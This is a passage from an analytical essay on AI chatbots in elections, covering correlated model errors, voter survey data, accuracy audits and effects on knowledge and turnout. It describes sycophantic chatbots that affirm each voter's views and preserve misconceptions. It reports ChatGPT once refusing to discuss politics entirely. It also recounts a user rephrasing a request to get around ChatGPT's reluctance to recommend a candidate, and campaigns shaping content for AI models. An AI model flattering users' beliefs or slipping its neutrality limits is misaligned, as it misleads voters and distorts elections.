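The individual students probably did benefit. If errors are squared, a group's error equals the average individual error minus the diversity of the estimates. Suppose the truth is 100 and two people guess 80 and 140. Their squared errors average 1,000, but the mean of their guesses is 110, which has a squared error of 100. If both switch to 110, the average individual squared error falls to 100 and the group's stays the same. So if diversity falls and the group's error doesn't change, the average member must have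 become more accurate. A chatbot could similarly make the average voter better informed without improving the election result.

The experiment is weaker evidence that social influence makes crowds worse, because the collective error fell slightly, especially when students saw the group's average. That drop may have been an accident, since the average was inflated and pulled low guesses upwards. *The power of social influence on estimation accuracy* (2015) also questions the result, citing earlier research in which people became more accurate after seeing statistics or arguments from others.

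Later work suggests that the effect of social influence depends on the crowd. *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012) reproduced an earlier experiment's results in a mathematical model and concluded that influence can help or harm, depending on how diverse and accurate people are at the start. *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence* (Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues, 2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on both the initial estimates and how far influence is concentrated in a few people. A chatbot that everyone consults would be an extreme case of such concentration.

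### How similar AI answers are

Using different chatbots would keep voters' sources varied only if those chatbots made different mistakes. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 25 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, to 100 open-ended requests. A program scored how close two answers were in meaning, where 1 is identical. Answers from different models had average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82. When 50 answers came from the same model, their average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

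Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these scores exaggerate the problem. Two answers to the same request share a subject and a format, so they score highly even when their ideas differ. Between 20 and 32 per cent of such pairs scored above 0.8. The original pairs did so two to three times as often, so some real similarity remains. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent of the answers about time still included the river. But changing the instructions made answers more varied, and neither group compared the models with people, who may also mention rivers often.

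Writing with AI can make people's work more alike too. In an experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser (2024), people wrote short stories with or without ideas from GPT-4. Readers found the AI-assisted stories more creative on average, but those stories resembled one another more. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that argumentative essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, a model trained on human feedback, but not with the original GPT-3. Similar essays don't necessarily lead to similar votes, though, and a creative task, such as writing a metaphor for time, has no wrong answer.

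Questions with right answers give better evidence of shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model.

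Kohli applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth 2.2 independent ones. Panels of ten people were worth four to six independent people. Using models from different companies hardly helped, and Claude and Gemini made the most similar errors of any pair.

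A voter who asks several chatbots may therefore take their agreement too seriously. When all nine of Kohli's models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.02 per cent if their errors had been independent. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that good independent advisers should often disagree. If 20 such advisers are each right 90 per cent of the time, at least two will dissent in about 61 per cent of cases, although the majority is almost always right.

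*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) tested whether errors shared by AI models had spread to people. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old, forecast the answers to 568 questions from Metaculus, a website where people predict events. The correlation between the models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 for people. The true gap may be smaller, because the human figure comes from other research and surprising events would make any set of forecasters wrong together.

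After ChatGPT's release, Metaculus users' forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but no more than would be expected if users were just learning the truth. The test would have missed a modest effect about three times in four. Metaculus users are also unusually skilled and were more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to copy them. Before ChatGPT, users' errors already varied across subjects in much the same way as the models' errors, with a correlation of 0.87. That correlation covers only five subjects, but it suggests that models may partly repeat mistakes people already share.

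*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Axel Abels and Tom Lenaerts in which groups combining people and AI models outperformed groups of only people or only models. The models were more accurate individually, while the people were more varied. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes that a weaker forecaster with unrelated errors can add more to a group than a stronger one who repeats what the group already has. An electorate could benefit in the same way if enough voters kept judging for themselves.

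### A shared adviser that knows the answer

Shared influence is useful when the source is right. *Personalized Large Language Models Can Increase the Belief Accuracy of Social Networks* (Proma, Pate and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,265 people around the 2024 American election. Participants rated how strongly they believed true or false political statements about subjects such as immigration and inflation. They then read responses from three other people, or from two people and a chatbot based on GPT-4o mini, and could change their ratings.

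On a five-point scale, people moved 0.35 points towards the truth with the chatbot present and 0.10 without it. They also chose whom to follow in later rounds, and 70 per cent followed the chatbot at least once. People who had encountered it tended to follow participants with more accurate beliefs. The chatbot could therefore improve both people's own beliefs and the information they received from one another.

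The researchers had told the chatbot which statements were true, so the experiment can't show what happens when a shared adviser makes mistakes. Proma and colleagues warn that a malicious chatbot with the same design might spread falsehoods. The chatbot adapted its sources and style to each person but argued for the same conclusion with everyone. With this kind of personalization, a mistaken chatbot would give people the same wrong answer in different words.

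### When each voter gets a different answer

A sycophantic chatbot gives different conclusions to voters who disagree. If it agrees with what each of the 1,001 voters already thinks, their errors stay independent and the majority is still right 99.9 per cent of the time. If they all copied a chatbot that was right 80 per cent of the time, the majority would be right only 80 per cent of the time, so flattery would harm the result less than good advice that everyone followed.

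But the flattered voters learn nothing, so each is still right only 55 per cent of the time. They may also be more confident, as people were after using the default chatbot in Batista and Griffiths's number game. If most voters start with the same misconception, a chatbot that agrees with them will preserve it, whereas a more independent one might correct it. A campaign could also use sycophancy to create a shared error. If its advertisements get thousands of people to ask why a judge is soft on crime, a chatbot that accepts the premise will give them all much the same misleading answer.

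When a chatbot tailors its answers to a voter's party, the resulting errors cancel out only if the parties are evenly matched. Suppose it misleads a tenth of each party's supporters into voting for their own party's position on a measure. In a county that is 70 per cent Democratic and 30 per cent Republican, 7 per cent of voters are misled into backing the Democratic position and 3 per cent the Republican one, a net error of 4 per cent of the electorate.

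Uniform answers are also easier to check. If a chatbot gives everyone the same wrong account of a ballot measure, a journalist can find the mistake by asking once, and the company can correct it for everyone. If the error appears only for users who seem elderly or conservative, testers have to simulate many kinds of user to find it.

A chatbot could instead give everyone the same checked facts without a recommendation. If this raised voters' accuracy from 55 to 65 per cent while they still decided for themselves, the share of the electorate that would have to copy an adviser before it could decide the result would rise from 9 to 23 per cent.

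## Voters' use of chatbots in elections from 2024 to 2026

Chatbots can affect an election as a shared adviser only if enough voters consult them. In surveys since 2024, the share who ask chatbots about politics ranges from 8 to 44 per cent, mostly because the surveys asked different questions.

### How many voters ask

For *Conversational AI Increases Political Knowledge as Effectively as Self-Directed Internet Search* (2025), Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,499 eligible British voters in the four days after the July 2024 general election. Most of the researchers worked at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI. In the previous four weeks, 32 per cent of chatbot users, or 13 per cent of all eligible voters, had asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs.

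The paper describes this as information relevant to people's electoral choice, but the question covered current affairs in general, so someone who had asked only about a foreign war would count. When the same people picked from a list the sources they had used to find out about politics, only 9 per cent picked chatbots and 54 per cent picked television. Perhaps people who had asked ChatGPT one or two political questions didn't think of it as a source.

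American polls vary even more. In March 2026 the polling company Verasight asked 1,000 adults why they used chatbots to learn about politics. *Views on AI in elections* (Verasight, 2026) reports that 56 per cent said they never did, which leaves 44 per cent who did at least occasionally. "Never" was one of the answers offered, but asking people why they used chatbots may have encouraged them to give a reason.

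Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May poll of 1,892 registered voters by Change Research. Only 15 per cent said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, and 58 per cent said they were very unlikely to. Van Green's (2026) *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* reports the lowest figure. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in mid-October, three weeks before the midterms, 8 per cent were using chatbots to find information about the elections.

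| Survey | Date | Question | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024 | Asked a chatbot about politics or current affairs in the past four weeks | 13% |
| Luettgau and colleagues | July 2024 | Used chatbots as a source on politics in the past four weeks | 9% |
| Verasight | March 2026 | Ever use chatbots to inform themselves about politics | 44% |
| Caucus AI | May 2026 | Likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates | 15% |
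| Van Green | October 2026 | Are using chatbots for information on the 2026 elections | 8% |

In the American polls, the share falls as the question narrows from politics at any time to one set of elections. The May poll also asked about plans, which people may not carry out, and it covered registered voters, who follow politics more than other adults. So the figures don't show that use fell during 2026, or that Americans use chatbots for politics less than the British did in 2024.

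Pew Research Center's estimates of how many adults get news from chatbots vary with the wording of the question. In August 2025, 25 per cent said they got news from chatbots at least rarely. In February 2026, 13 per cent said they used chatbots for getting news (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*). The lower figure does not seem to reflect a fall in use, since Haner (2026), in *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots*, reports that news use has risen slightly since 2025.

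By early December, it seems no one had published a survey asking Americans after the 3 November vote how they had used chatbots. The October figure may therefore miss people who first used a chatbot while filling out their ballots.

It also leaves out people who read AI answers without opening a chatbot. In the May poll, 62 per cent expected to use Google Search to learn about candidates, and Google often puts an AI summary above its results. Gottfried and colleagues found that 60 per cent of adults read such summaries. In December, 77 per cent said they came across them at least sometimes (Eddy, 2026, *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*). Nobody has established how many of those summaries concern elections.

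### What they ask for

Most people who use chatbots for elections want facts. *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026) reports that, in Pew's October survey, 76 per cent of these users looked for candidates' positions, 71 per cent checked something they had heard or read elsewhere, and 65 per cent wanted to know about candidates' lives and careers. Forty per cent looked for suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for, and the same share asked about registration, polling places or voting by mail. These percentages come from 427 people, so each could be off by about six points.

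Forty per cent of 8 per cent is about 3 per cent of adults. Even if they had all followed the same suggestion, they would have been well below the 9 per cent at which a shared adviser decides the result in the previous section's example. The share could be higher in a local race that few people know anything about.

More people may be willing to ask a chatbot for help choosing a candidate than have done so. In Verasight's poll, 37 per cent were comfortable with doing this, including almost half of those aged 30 to 49, and 63 per cent were uncomfortable. In the May poll, 9 per cent of undecided voters, whom a chatbot might most easily influence, planned to use one, compared with 15 per cent of Democratic voters and 17 per cent of Republican voters. Undecided voters were also less likely to plan on using any of the other sources.

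NPR spoke to voters who used chatbots to research minor races with little news coverage, make tables comparing candidates for governor, and check viral claims. One of them, Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over his ballot with ChatGPT. He asked it for a list of every race, then described his political principles. He usually votes Republican, but he votes for a Democrat or a third party if the Republican belongs to the Make America Great Again movement.

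Johnson's rule is a party shortcut with an exception for some Republicans, and a ballot doesn't show which ones. ChatGPT helped him apply the rule but also gave him details that the rule doesn't use. On immigration, where he leans left, it listed the record of the Republican senator, Shelley Moore Capito. It found less about her opponent, Rachel Fetty Anderson, and wrote that it had avoided attributing "generic Democratic positions without evidence" to her.

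A voter relying on the party label would have assumed Johnson held those positions, and would probably have been right. ChatGPT was cautious and avoided stereotyping Johnson, but it gave a detailed record for one candidate and little for the other. This could help either candidate, depending on what a voter thinks of the record.

Spending hours discussing a ballot with a chatbot is hardly low-effort judgement, but other voters mainly wanted to save time. In the New York Times story that The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted, Jeremiah Hain, a psychotherapist in Los Angeles, said he didn't have the time or desire to do his usual research, so he asked ChatGPT to help him choose candidates for mayor and other offices. David Rand, who studies AI persuasion, gave a chatbot an hour-long video of a school board forum and asked which candidates best matched his values. He then checked his choices with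 friends who knew more about local politics, which many voters could also do.

### What the companies allow

The companies that make the main chatbots say their products should not take sides. OpenAI says in its election policy, quoted by NPR, that it monitors bias "to keep ChatGPT's responses politically neutral". Anthropic says Claude should give balanced answers and help people reach their own conclusions. When users ask Claude about elections, it displays a banner pointing them to TurboVote, a nonpartisan voter information service.

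The chatbots distinguish between stating their own preference and applying the user's. ChatGPT told Adam Johnson that it shouldn't tell him how to vote but could compare candidates by criteria he chose. He recalled that in an earlier conversation it had refused to discuss politics at all.

The distinction between comparing candidates and recommending one is sensible, but users can easily get around it. When Chris Johnson of Georgia asked which candidate was the most libertarian, ChatGPT at first resisted. After he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, it named Brad Raffensperger, who was running for governor. The day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates and getting voting facts wrong (*AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*).

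Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, a government-funded website, has long matched voters to parties by asking for their views on a list of issues and scoring the parties by a fixed formula. A chatbot asked to do the same has no such formula for the user to inspect, and it may weigh the same issues differently the next day.

To audit chatbots' recommendations properly, researchers would describe many voters' values to a chatbot and test whether it picks the candidate who best fits each voter, much as Lau and Redlawsk calculate a correct vote. Atkinson and Saproza come close to this in their work on German voters. Cen and colleagues' audit of chatbots in the 2024 American election was far larger, with more than 16 million answers according to Kulp (2025), but it examined how the models described the candidates, not whether their advice suited the voter.

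### How accurate the answers are

Chatbots have become much better at basic facts about voting. For *AI and Elections*, the States United Democracy Center, an American nonprofit, put common questions to ChatGPT and Google's AI search summaries in two rounds and checked the 899 answers against official state websites. In autumn 2025, 8.2 per cent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 per cent of Google's contained a factual error. In January and February 2026, the researchers found no errors in either.

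Part of that improvement may come from Google making fewer claims that could be false. Around 2 February, it began answering many election questions with only a list of links. At least 79 of the 402 answers in the second round were of this kind. ChatGPT kept writing full answers, so its improvement is better evidence of progress. The second round also included more types of question than the first, although it covered three states instead of six.

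Many accurate answers were incomplete. When the researchers asked who was running for governor, ChatGPT left out declared candidates 88.9 per cent of the time, and Google's written summaries did so 44.4 per cent of the time. Many of the omissions were in answers about Arizona's race, which had at least nine candidates. Candidates were still entering these races, so the lists may have improved by November.

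Voters who ignore candidates with little chance of winning save some reading, and they know they are doing it. When a chatbot's list of candidates is incomplete, voters take a similar shortcut without choosing to. Thania Sanchez of States United told CyberScoop, in *AI is getting better at election facts*, that a voter who sees only a Republican and a Democrat may think nobody else is running.

States United considers it most important that an answer direct voters to their state's election website. ChatGPT did so in 39.4 per cent of its answers. Google did so in 55.6 per cent of its written summaries but in none of its lists of links. The standard is demanding, since a correct registration deadline is useful without a link, but voters can't tell whether a deadline is correct without checking it somewhere.

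Links help only if the linked sources support the answer. States United cites a study for The New York Times in which 37 to 56 per cent of Google's AI summaries, depending on the model, contained claims that their sources didn't support. The study tested general searches rather than election questions.

A second audit, by the company Forum AI, seems to contradict the first. Forum AI had experts judge more than 12,500 answers from four popular chatbots. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact-check*, written by one of those experts, reports that 90 per cent of answers to questions about the midterms were materially flawed. The experts counted partisan slant and links to foreign state-controlled media as flaws, as well as factual errors.

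Under a standard like that, most long answers will count as flawed. If each answer makes 20 claims and each claim has a 10 per cent chance of some flaw, 88 per cent of answers will have at least one flaw (1 − 0.9²⁰), even though 90 per cent of the claims are fine. So the newsletter's headline that the tools "are wrong 90% of the time" misdescribes the result. Questions about policies and candidates also leave more room for slant than questions about registration deadlines.

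Users notice some of these mistakes. Haner reports that 57 per cent of Americans who ever get news from chatbots say they come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, though this figure can't reflect errors they didn't notice.

Campaigns are also trying to influence what chatbots find. Isabel Linzer of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CyberScoop that campaigns now format their material so that AI models will use it, a practice called generative engine optimization. This can be as simple as publishing more pages with bullet points, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. If it works, an organised campaign could shape the answers that everyone in a district gets about a minor race.

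### Knowledge

Voters who don't ask a chatbot often search the internet, so Luettgau and colleagues compared the two methods. They had 1,147 people in Britain research two of four subjects: climate change, immigration, criminal justice and Covid-19 policy. Some used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a model from the French company Mistral, and the others used a search engine. Before and after their research, participants rated their agreement with eight true and eight false statements on a seven-point scale.

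Chatbots and search engines both made people's beliefs slightly more accurate. Belief in true statements rose by 0.13 points with chatbots and 0.08 with search engines, while belief in false statements fell by 0.18 points with chatbots and 0.10 with search engines. Chatbot users took about 18 minutes for both subjects, and search engine users took about 20.

The data from Luettgau and colleagues are not precise enough to establish their conclusion that chatbots and search worked equally well. They had decided in advance to treat any difference smaller than 0.05 as negligible. Their statistical model put the difference at 0.02, with a plausible range from −0.09 to 0.13, but showing equivalence would require the whole range to lie within 0.05 of zero. The overall benefit of doing research was 0.26 on the same scale, so chatbots could have been anywhere from a third less effective than search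 to 50% more effective. The results make it unlikely that chatbots left people much worse informed.

In a separate trial with 1,711 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to agree with users' beliefs or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither version affected beliefs differently from ordinary GPT-4o. This is surprising, given how much chatbots changed people's minds in the persuasion experiments. One possible reason is that participants had a factual question to answer, so they asked for information instead of debating an opinion. Another is that ordinary GPT-4o already agreed with people a great deal, as Batista and Griffiths found a later model did.

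These models had no access to the web, unlike most current chatbots. Many search engines now show AI summaries, so a voter choosing between a chatbot and a search engine is often choosing between two kinds of AI answer.

Ash and colleagues tested BallotBot in California against the official 144-page voter guide and found a clearer advantage for the chatbot. A chatbot seems to help most when the answer is hard to find. On questions that required reading deep into the guide, errors fell from 24 per cent to 11 per cent with BallotBot. On questions that the first page or two answered, BallotBot users were no more accurate and took about five seconds longer.

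The experiment's effects on curiosity were small in absolute terms. Time spent on a question that voters cared about rose by 80 per cent, from about 25 seconds to 45, but they were no more likely to find the answer. The share who looked at another proposition rose by 73 per cent, from about 7 to 12 per cent. During the following week, roughly one person in eight returned to either source.

BallotBot's advantage had disappeared by the time of the quiz a week later, and the two groups gave equally good reasons for how they planned to vote. These results matter less if voters use the chatbot while filling in their ballots, as Powers did.

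Chatbots can also protect voters against false rumours. In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) tested prebunking, which means refuting a false claim before people meet it, on 5,432 registered American voters in the last two weeks before the 2024 election. Some participants talked to a chatbot about either fraud by non-citizens or errors in voter rolls, and others read an AI-written article with the same information. A comparison group got AI material on other subjects, such as making a plan to vote. Everyone then read two real articles that made false or misleading claims, such as that dead people on New Mexico's rolls could affect thousands of votes.

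Both the chatbot and the article reduced belief in the rumours, and the effect was still present about a week after the election. Participants also became more sceptical of rumours that the material had not mentioned. The article worked about as well as the chatbot, but only a tenth of participants received the article, so the study could have missed a small difference. As in the persuasion experiments, the information seems to have mattered more than the conversation.

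### Confidence

Rafael Batista, co-author of the number-rule experiment, told NPR that people may leave conversations with a chatbot more confident "without necessarily learning more about the world".

BallotBot did not have this effect, since its users were no more confident overall than people who read the guide. Wrong answers and confidently wrong answers both fell by about 55 per cent. Ash and colleagues take the drop in confidently wrong answers to mean that the chatbot made people better at judging their own performance, but it may only reflect the drop in wrong answers overall.

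People who get political information from chatbots tend to trust it. In the British survey, 87 per cent of those who had used a chatbot for politics thought it was accurate, and 62 per cent thought it was politically neutral. These people chose to use chatbots, so they probably trusted them more to begin with. In 2024, most Americans did not trust AI to answer accurately (Swenson and Sanders, 2024, *Most Americans don’t trust AI, chatbots or search results*).

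*A nonpartisan source-grounded AI voter guide is perceived as trustworthy* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 American election. Those who used a chatbot that drew only on nonpartisan sources rated its information as trustworthy and unbiased. But Rathje and colleagues found that people also thought a chatbot was unbiased when it had instructions to agree with them, so an audit is still needed to check whether the information was good.

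Linegar and colleagues found that both the chatbot and the article raised trust in elections before the vote, and the increase seemed larger with the chatbot. The effect was weaker after the vote. The researchers think the election result outweighed it, since people whose side wins usually become more confident that the count was fair.

### Turnout and vote choice

The evidence on turnout is mixed and entirely self-reported. In the California and Texas experiment, people who used the voter guide reported stronger intentions to vote, but not everyone who intends to vote does so. When Ash and colleagues asked people after election day whether they had voted, BallotBot had no clear effect on their answers. More than a third of the original participants did not answer that last survey, and people who skip surveys may also be more likely to skip elections.

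In Britain, 40 per cent of those who had used chatbots for politics said doing so had affected how likely they were to vote, and about four in five of these said it had encouraged them to vote. People who look up politics just before an election are usually planning to vote anyway, so this is weak evidence that chatbots raised turnout.

Evidence on vote choice is even scarcer. BallotBot had no clear effect on how many people voted "yes" on the propositions, but the estimates were too imprecise to rule out a modest one. In the British trial, which measured opinions instead of votes, doing research moved people towards progressive positions about equally whether they used a chatbot or a search engine.

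An unchanged share of "yes" votes can also hide changes that matter. If better information leads 5 per cent of voters to switch from "yes" to "no" and another 5 per cent to switch the other way, the total stays the same, even though these voters may now be choosing the option that better fits their values. Researchers would need to measure correct voting to detect this, which neither the BallotBot study nor Luettgau and colleagues did.

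The voter guide in California and Texas led its users to report warmer feelings towards supporters of the opposing party. It is unknown whether that would make anyone less likely to follow their own party.

### Whether the fears were overstated

Simon and Altay argued in 2025 that people had exaggerated AI's influence on elections. Their main reason was that voters are hard to persuade. Most voters already have political loyalties, and making false content cheaper to produce doesn't give it a larger audience.

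The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that concerns about chatbots in elections may be "somewhat exaggerated". But that conclusion is based on what people learned, and a chatbot could inform voters accurately and still sway their choices by leaving things out.

*Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) reports that the share of American adults who had used a chatbot rose from 33 per cent in 2024 to 49 per cent in 2026, although Pew changed its question in between. Political use could grow quickly too. Caucus AI points out that 4 per cent of American voters looked for political information online in 1996, and 29 per cent did in 2004.

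This growth weakens part of Simon and Altay's argument. A voter who asks a chatbot about the water board is already paying attention and may have no loyalty to overcome. The argument still applies well to a presidential race, where most voters made up their minds long ago.

Caucus AI calls the 15 per cent who planned to use chatbots "potentially decisive" in close races. They could be, but only if chatbots move them in the same direction. Suppose 3 per cent of voters ask a chatbot how to choose, and chatbots move a net one in ten of them from one candidate to the other. The margin would change by 0.6 percentage points, enough to decide only a very close race. Nobody has shown that chatbots changed the result of an election in 2024 or 2026, but the studies so far could hardly have detected an effect that small.
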